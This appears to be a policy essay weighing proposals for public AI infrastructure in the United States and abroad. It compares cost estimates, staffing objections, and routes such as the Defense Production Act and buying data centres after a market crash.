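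California has the most ambitious plan but has made the least progress. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 53, called for a framework for CalCompute, a public computing resource. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *California researchers are mapping public AI resources*, reported that the state left the project out of its budget in May 2026. An independent group then formed a consortium with the state's approval and began to survey California's existing computing resources. Its report is due by 1 January 2027.

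In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that CalCompute be publicly owned and operated, as Narechania and Sitaraman would like. But the agency mainly wants to give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced AI systems for safety, rather than to compete with AWS. It would fund the project with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verification organisations.

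California has negotiated a 50 percent discount for state agencies on Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The state had no public cloud or model to use as leverage, so a buyer's size alone can sometimes secure a good price, though other customers do not share the saving.

Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) is the clearest public option in the table. It is publicly funded and publicly run, and it is open to companies working on AI as well as to researchers. Sitaraman and Parek call it small compared with private infrastructure, however. A few American states are also opening their machines to business. Utah's supercomputer, Redtail, is meant for the state's universities, public bodies and "commercial sector", according to the University of Utah's *Redtail*.

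Sitaraman and Parek warn that public projects could entrench the dominant chip makers even while increasing competition among cloud providers. Britain tried to avoid this with Dawn, a research supercomputer at Cambridge. Its designers chose Intel GPUs because Nvidia's proprietary software would have tied them to Nvidia's hardware, while Intel's open-source alternative also runs on other companies' chips. Sitaraman and Parek could not yet tell whether the choice would make the machine less competitive.

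India's programme does not meet the tests of public ownership and operation, yet it may do more to restrain prices than NAIRR or Empire AI. Ten companies bid to supply more than 18,000 GPUs, which they still own and must offer at discounted rates for an initial 36 months. The rates are below the world price, and Sitaraman and Parek suggest that the companies' other clients may now demand similar terms, though they do not report that any client has succeeded. Favouring the cheapest bids also encourages companies to offer old GPUs. But if the discounts spread to other clients, India will have achieved some of what Narechania and Sitaraman want from a public option, even though the government does not own the GPUs.

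## Wider public AI plans and the objections on cost, scale and staffing

"Public AI" is a loose name for AI resources that the public funds, owns or governs. Narechania and Sitaraman propose one of the more modest plans, a government-run cloud that would rent computing to developers and researchers, mainly to increase competition. The larger plans mostly have other aims, such as democratic control or national security, and they would cost much more.

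### Publicly built models

In *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) argue that the government should build the models too. A new federal agency would develop foundation models and offer them to all American consumers "at a reasonable and reliable cost". It might also run a basic chatbot, leaving specialised products to private firms.

They expect these models to set a baseline of price, quality and ethics that companies would have to match. But their main aim is for democratic institutions, rather than companies, to decide what data a model is trained on and whose interests its safeguards protect. A public model could, for example, use only public-domain works, licensed content and data that people had agreed to share.

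The agency could still buy its computing from private providers. A public model trained on Microsoft's servers would compete with OpenAI but also bring Azure more business, so this plan is no substitute for a government-run cloud.

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, also want publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. A national agency could run them, or library-like organisations could help people use a range of models. They see a main benefit in governments learning how to regulate AI by building it. They admit that a public model must be at least competitive with private ones or "risk irrelevance". An unpopular model could still be useful to scientists studying how it works, but it would put no pressure on private firms.

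### Plans that include private and civic providers

The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public AI, has a longer list of proposals: public computing, data and models; consumer services that combine them; and projects that the market neglects, such as a medical AI for people with little access to doctors. Everyone would have access for free or at cost. Competition is one of its several aims. The group says the public must have ultimate control, but the government need not own everything. Philanthropies or companies could help pay if they could not take over the results later.

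Under this looser view of ownership, the Public AI Network lists NAIRR as an example of public computing. In the same year, Sitaraman and Pascal called it "not truly public" because of its corporate donors.

The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also published a plan for public AI in 2024. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, describe it as a mix of public, civic and commercial projects that meet needs the market does not. Mozilla does not want any company or national government to decide AI's future alone, and it treats dependence on government money as a risk. Sieker and colleagues object that the plan offers no concrete way to reduce the existing dependence on big technology companies.

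A public AI plan written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung would have the state coordinate other organisations rather than run everything itself. The goal is to keep at least one fully open-source model available that is nearly as capable as the best private models. Public computers would mainly serve open-source developers and research institutions.

Sieker and colleagues also rank projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness". Meta's release of PyTorch is at level one, government-funded supercomputers are at level three, and Spain's Alia, built with public data, models and computing, is at level six. OLMo, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, reaches level five even though it relies on commercial computing. This ranking is reasonable if the aim is openness, but it is a poor guide to competition between clouds, because a public supercomputer could take customers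 from private clouds, while training a model on rented servers gives them more business.

None of these plans requires the government to own part of an AI company. Public shareholding, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in a June 2026 bill, would give the public a stake in existing firms but would not create a new supplier.

### The national security case

Sitaraman and Pascal go furthest, proposing that the government fund, own and run an AI stack alongside private ones, which it would regulate like utilities. The government would build data centres, train and host models in them, organise public data and hire many AI specialists. The main purpose would be to meet the government's security needs and address neglected public problems, with more competition as a further benefit.

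Many people in the national security debate argue that America should not restrain its largest technology companies because it needs them to stay ahead of China. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that firms with little competition tend to stop innovating. Defenders of big companies often cite the inventions of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, but the government regulated AT&T's rates and required it to serve the public. Sitaraman and Pascal add that the interests of American technology companies do not always match the national interest, since many operate in China, manufacture there or have tried to enter its market.

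They also argue that companies invest too little in AI safety because it is a public good. They conclude that the government should be able to build frontier models (the most capable ones) and test them itself. If a dangerously powerful model appears, they would prefer that public employees in a classified facility encounter it first, rather than company engineers under pressure to release a product.

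Lockwood replies that the leading developers already guard their facilities at least as well as the government guards classified data centres, and that nobody he knows in the industry plans to release a superintelligence without enough testing. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. Sitaraman and Pascal's argument also has a gap, because public researchers could get the access they need to test frontier models through a law or a contract, which would cost less than training a rival model.

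### Cost and scale

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) put the expected capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion for 2026. NAIRR's operations centre will get at most about $7 million a year. The companies' figure is about 100,000 times as large. NAIRR also uses donated computing and existing supercomputers, and not all of the companies' spending is for AI, but no plausible correction for these differences would come close to closing the gap.

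A single data centre makes a better comparison. According to Sieker and colleagues, Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to train its Grok model, and doubled it by the end of the year. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) puts the price of an H100 at up to $30,000. At that price, 200,000 of them would cost $6 billion, excluding the building, network and electricity.

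The table converts several public budgets into H100s at $30,000 each, and into the time the five companies take to spend the same amount.

| Budget | Amount | H100s it could buy | Time for the five companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre, whole award | $35 million | 1,200 | 26 minutes |
| One of the three funding rounds that NAIRR's planners wanted | $750 million | 25,000 | 9 hours |
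| An agency the size of NIST, for one year | $1.65 billion | 55,000 | 21 hours |
| All three NAIRR rounds | $2.25 billion | 75,000 | 28 hours |
| xAI's 2024 cluster, chips only | $6 billion | 200,000 | 3 days |

Sanders and colleagues suggest the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had 3,400 staff in 2023, as a guide to the size of their proposed agency. If that agency spent its whole first-year budget on chips, it would have about a quarter as many as xAI had in 2024. The cost of competing at the frontier has probably risen since then.

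Research access is affordable. Five thousand H100s would cost $150 million and give each of NAIRR's about 800 projects six chips around the clock. Offering older or open models is affordable too, because a public service can start from a model someone else has trained, as Vincent and colleagues allow. Taiwan's government had put only a little over $7 million into its own language model by early 2024.

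The Bertelsmann plan is harder to judge. DeepSeek's example suggests that getting close to the frontier can be fairly cheap, but a public developer would have to catch up again with every new generation of models.

Training frontier models, as Sitaraman and Pascal's plan seems to require, would take billions of dollars every year. The United States could afford this, since Congress provided about $50 billion through the CHIPS Act to support domestic chip production. But none of the public budgets in the table would be enough. A cloud with 25,000 GPUs would also be too small to have much effect on world prices, however useful it was to researchers.

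The cost of owning computers also depends on how long they last. NAIRR's planners assumed six years, which would make a $750 million system cost $125 million a year. If it were useful for only three years, the annual cost would double to $250 million. Even the companies seem unsure how long their GPUs will be useful. Ramzanali notes that they have changed the periods over which they write them off, and that some financial experts think these changes do not match changes in the technology and in how it is bought.

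On the other hand, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year ("AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology"). The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Older machines also benefit to the extent that these savings come from better models rather than better chips. A public data centre bought in 2026 might therefore do more useful work in 2028 than when it opened, as long as good open models keep appearing.

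The falling cost of a given AI capability helps programmes that run open models, but not those that train frontier models, because the capability they aim for keeps rising. It also weakens the case for using a public model to restrain prices. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a public service that took three years to build would face competitors whose costs for the same capability had fallen about 2,200-fold. It weakens the case for public computing less, because a start-up training its own model pays for GPU time, which may not get cheaper nearly as fast.

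### Staffing and operation

Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and stresses that he speaks only for himself, considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that the government can hire "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood says that no such people exist in AI, and that the government would have to pay its specialists more than the president earns to compete with industry. He argues that training its own experts would not help, because they could leave for better pay once trained. He expects skilled people to keep choosing the private sector until the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a culture that supports its best people.

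He thinks the work itself would also put people off, because the government decides by consensus, which he compares to moving at the pace of the slowest thinker, and because managers have little power to deal with a bad employee, who can demoralise everyone else.

Lapses in the federal budget could also leave a public system idle. Lockwood points out that private companies would not tolerate a data centre full of GPUs sitting idle for days or weeks. If a $750 million system lasts three to six years, each idle month wastes $10 million to $21 million of its value. Lockwood's own experience suggests that having a contractor with some money in reserve run the machines would partly solve this. He was a contractor on government work when Congress failed to pass a budget, and his employer kept paying him. Contractors already run several national laboratories.

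Lockwood's last objection is that Sitaraman and Pascal's plan would spend most of its money duplicating infrastructure and models that industry already has, rather than on applications for neglected public problems. They say that public AI would "complement" private AI, which he finds hard to distinguish from "compete against, poorly". He would like to see one of the government's largest supercomputers train a trillion-parameter model to completion, rather than run only a few training steps for a research paper.

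Sitaraman and Pascal had anticipated some of this in their paper. They argue that public AI would add to private investment without displacing it and serve needs that companies neglect. They cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which sped up Covid vaccines, as proof that the government can innovate when the need is urgent. They also see the need to hire many technologists as "a feature, not a bug", because outsourcing has left the government with too little technical skill. Sitaraman had already co-written a proposal for a US Artificial Intelligence Service, listed in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

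The reply proposes a whole AI stack but contains no budget, which is a serious omission. Sitaraman and Pascal doubt that the $455 million requested for FASST, a Department of Energy AI programme, would be enough for its aims, but they do not say how much would be.

The historical examples are also weaker than they look. Lockwood calls the comparison with the moon landing "a joke", because going to the moon was not profitable, while AI is already part of profitable products. The government did not have to outbid a private moon industry for its engineers. Ramzanali cites an estimate that the five companies' 2026 capital spending will be a larger share of the American economy than Apollo or the Manhattan Project was at its peak. Operation Warp Speed relied heavily on private drug companies, so it is better evidence for partnership than for public ownership. Vincent and colleagues use the Covid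 vaccines as an example of the government's skill in bringing outside organisations together.

The argument about building skills is better, and it does not require a frontier model. A public centre that runs standard GPUs and open models mostly needs engineers and system administrators of the kind that the national laboratories and the San Diego and Texas centres already employ. Lockwood's point about pay is therefore a much stronger objection to Sitaraman and Pascal's stack than to a research cloud. A cloud meant to win paying customers from AWS would fall in between, because it would need people who can run a commercial service reliably. Slow decisions and budget lapses could disrupt any of these projects.

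### Obtaining the hardware through the Defense Production Act

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the policy centre that Sitaraman directs, has published two ideas for making hardware easier to get. One is Joel Dodge's proposal to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president intervene in the economy to secure supplies for national defence.

One part of the Act lets the president buy critical goods for the government's use. The president must first declare that the goods are essential to national defence, that supply would otherwise fall short, and that buying them under the Act is the most practical and cost-effective solution. Purchases above $50 million need approval from Congress. But the president can waive these conditions by determining that a shortage would severely harm national defence, and Dodge notes that presidents often do. Another part gives the government's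 orders priority, so Nvidia would have to fill them before those of other customers.

The money would come from a fund that the Act generally caps at $750 million. The whole fund would buy at most 25,000 H100s, and a purchase at the $50 million limit would cover fewer than 1,700. Dodge suggests using these chips to expand the NAIRR pilot into a public cloud, which might serve mainly the government at first and open to other users later.

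This route needs no new appropriation, but it makes the chips cheaper only if the government can negotiate a discount. Dodge concedes that the purchases could displace important private uses in the short term. Newer cloud providers such as CoreWeave could be among those that lose out.

The plan also depends on a president who wants a public cloud and will treat it as a matter of defence. Presidents have used the Act for very different purposes. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* finds its use inconsistent and poorly coordinated, and Tucker and Dodge (2026), in *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, describe a president with other priorities. Congress must also renew the Act periodically, so the plan still depends partly on Congress.

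### Buying data centres after a crash

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the same centre, proposes that the government wait for a crash and buy data centres cheaply. He argues that companies are investing far more than their revenue can justify. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimated that it would require $650 billion in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $17 billion in 2025.

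If investors lose confidence, some companies that rent out GPUs and special-purpose companies that own data centres could go bankrupt. Courts might then auction their buildings and servers. Ramzanali suggests that Congress let national laboratories and state computing programmes buy them for a public cloud, perhaps through NAIRR. He warns the government not to push up the price by bidding too eagerly.

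This would partly answer Lockwood's complaint about duplication, since the government would be using machines that nobody else wanted at their original price. It would also protect researchers after a crash, when Ramzanali expects companies to quickly cut the kind of research support that NAIRR relies on.

But the plan depends on a crash that may not happen. AI revenue has grown very fast since 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd, in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. That is still far below $650 billion, but much closer to it than revenue was when Ramzanali wrote.

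By the time of an auction, the chips might also be several years old, good enough for research and open models but not for frontier training. Amazon or Microsoft might outbid the government if they still had cash. If they did not, computing would probably be cheap for everyone, and there would be less need for a public cloud to restrain prices until the market recovered. Congress would have to find the money to buy and run data centres during a downturn, when Ramzanali also wants it to expand unemployment insurance.
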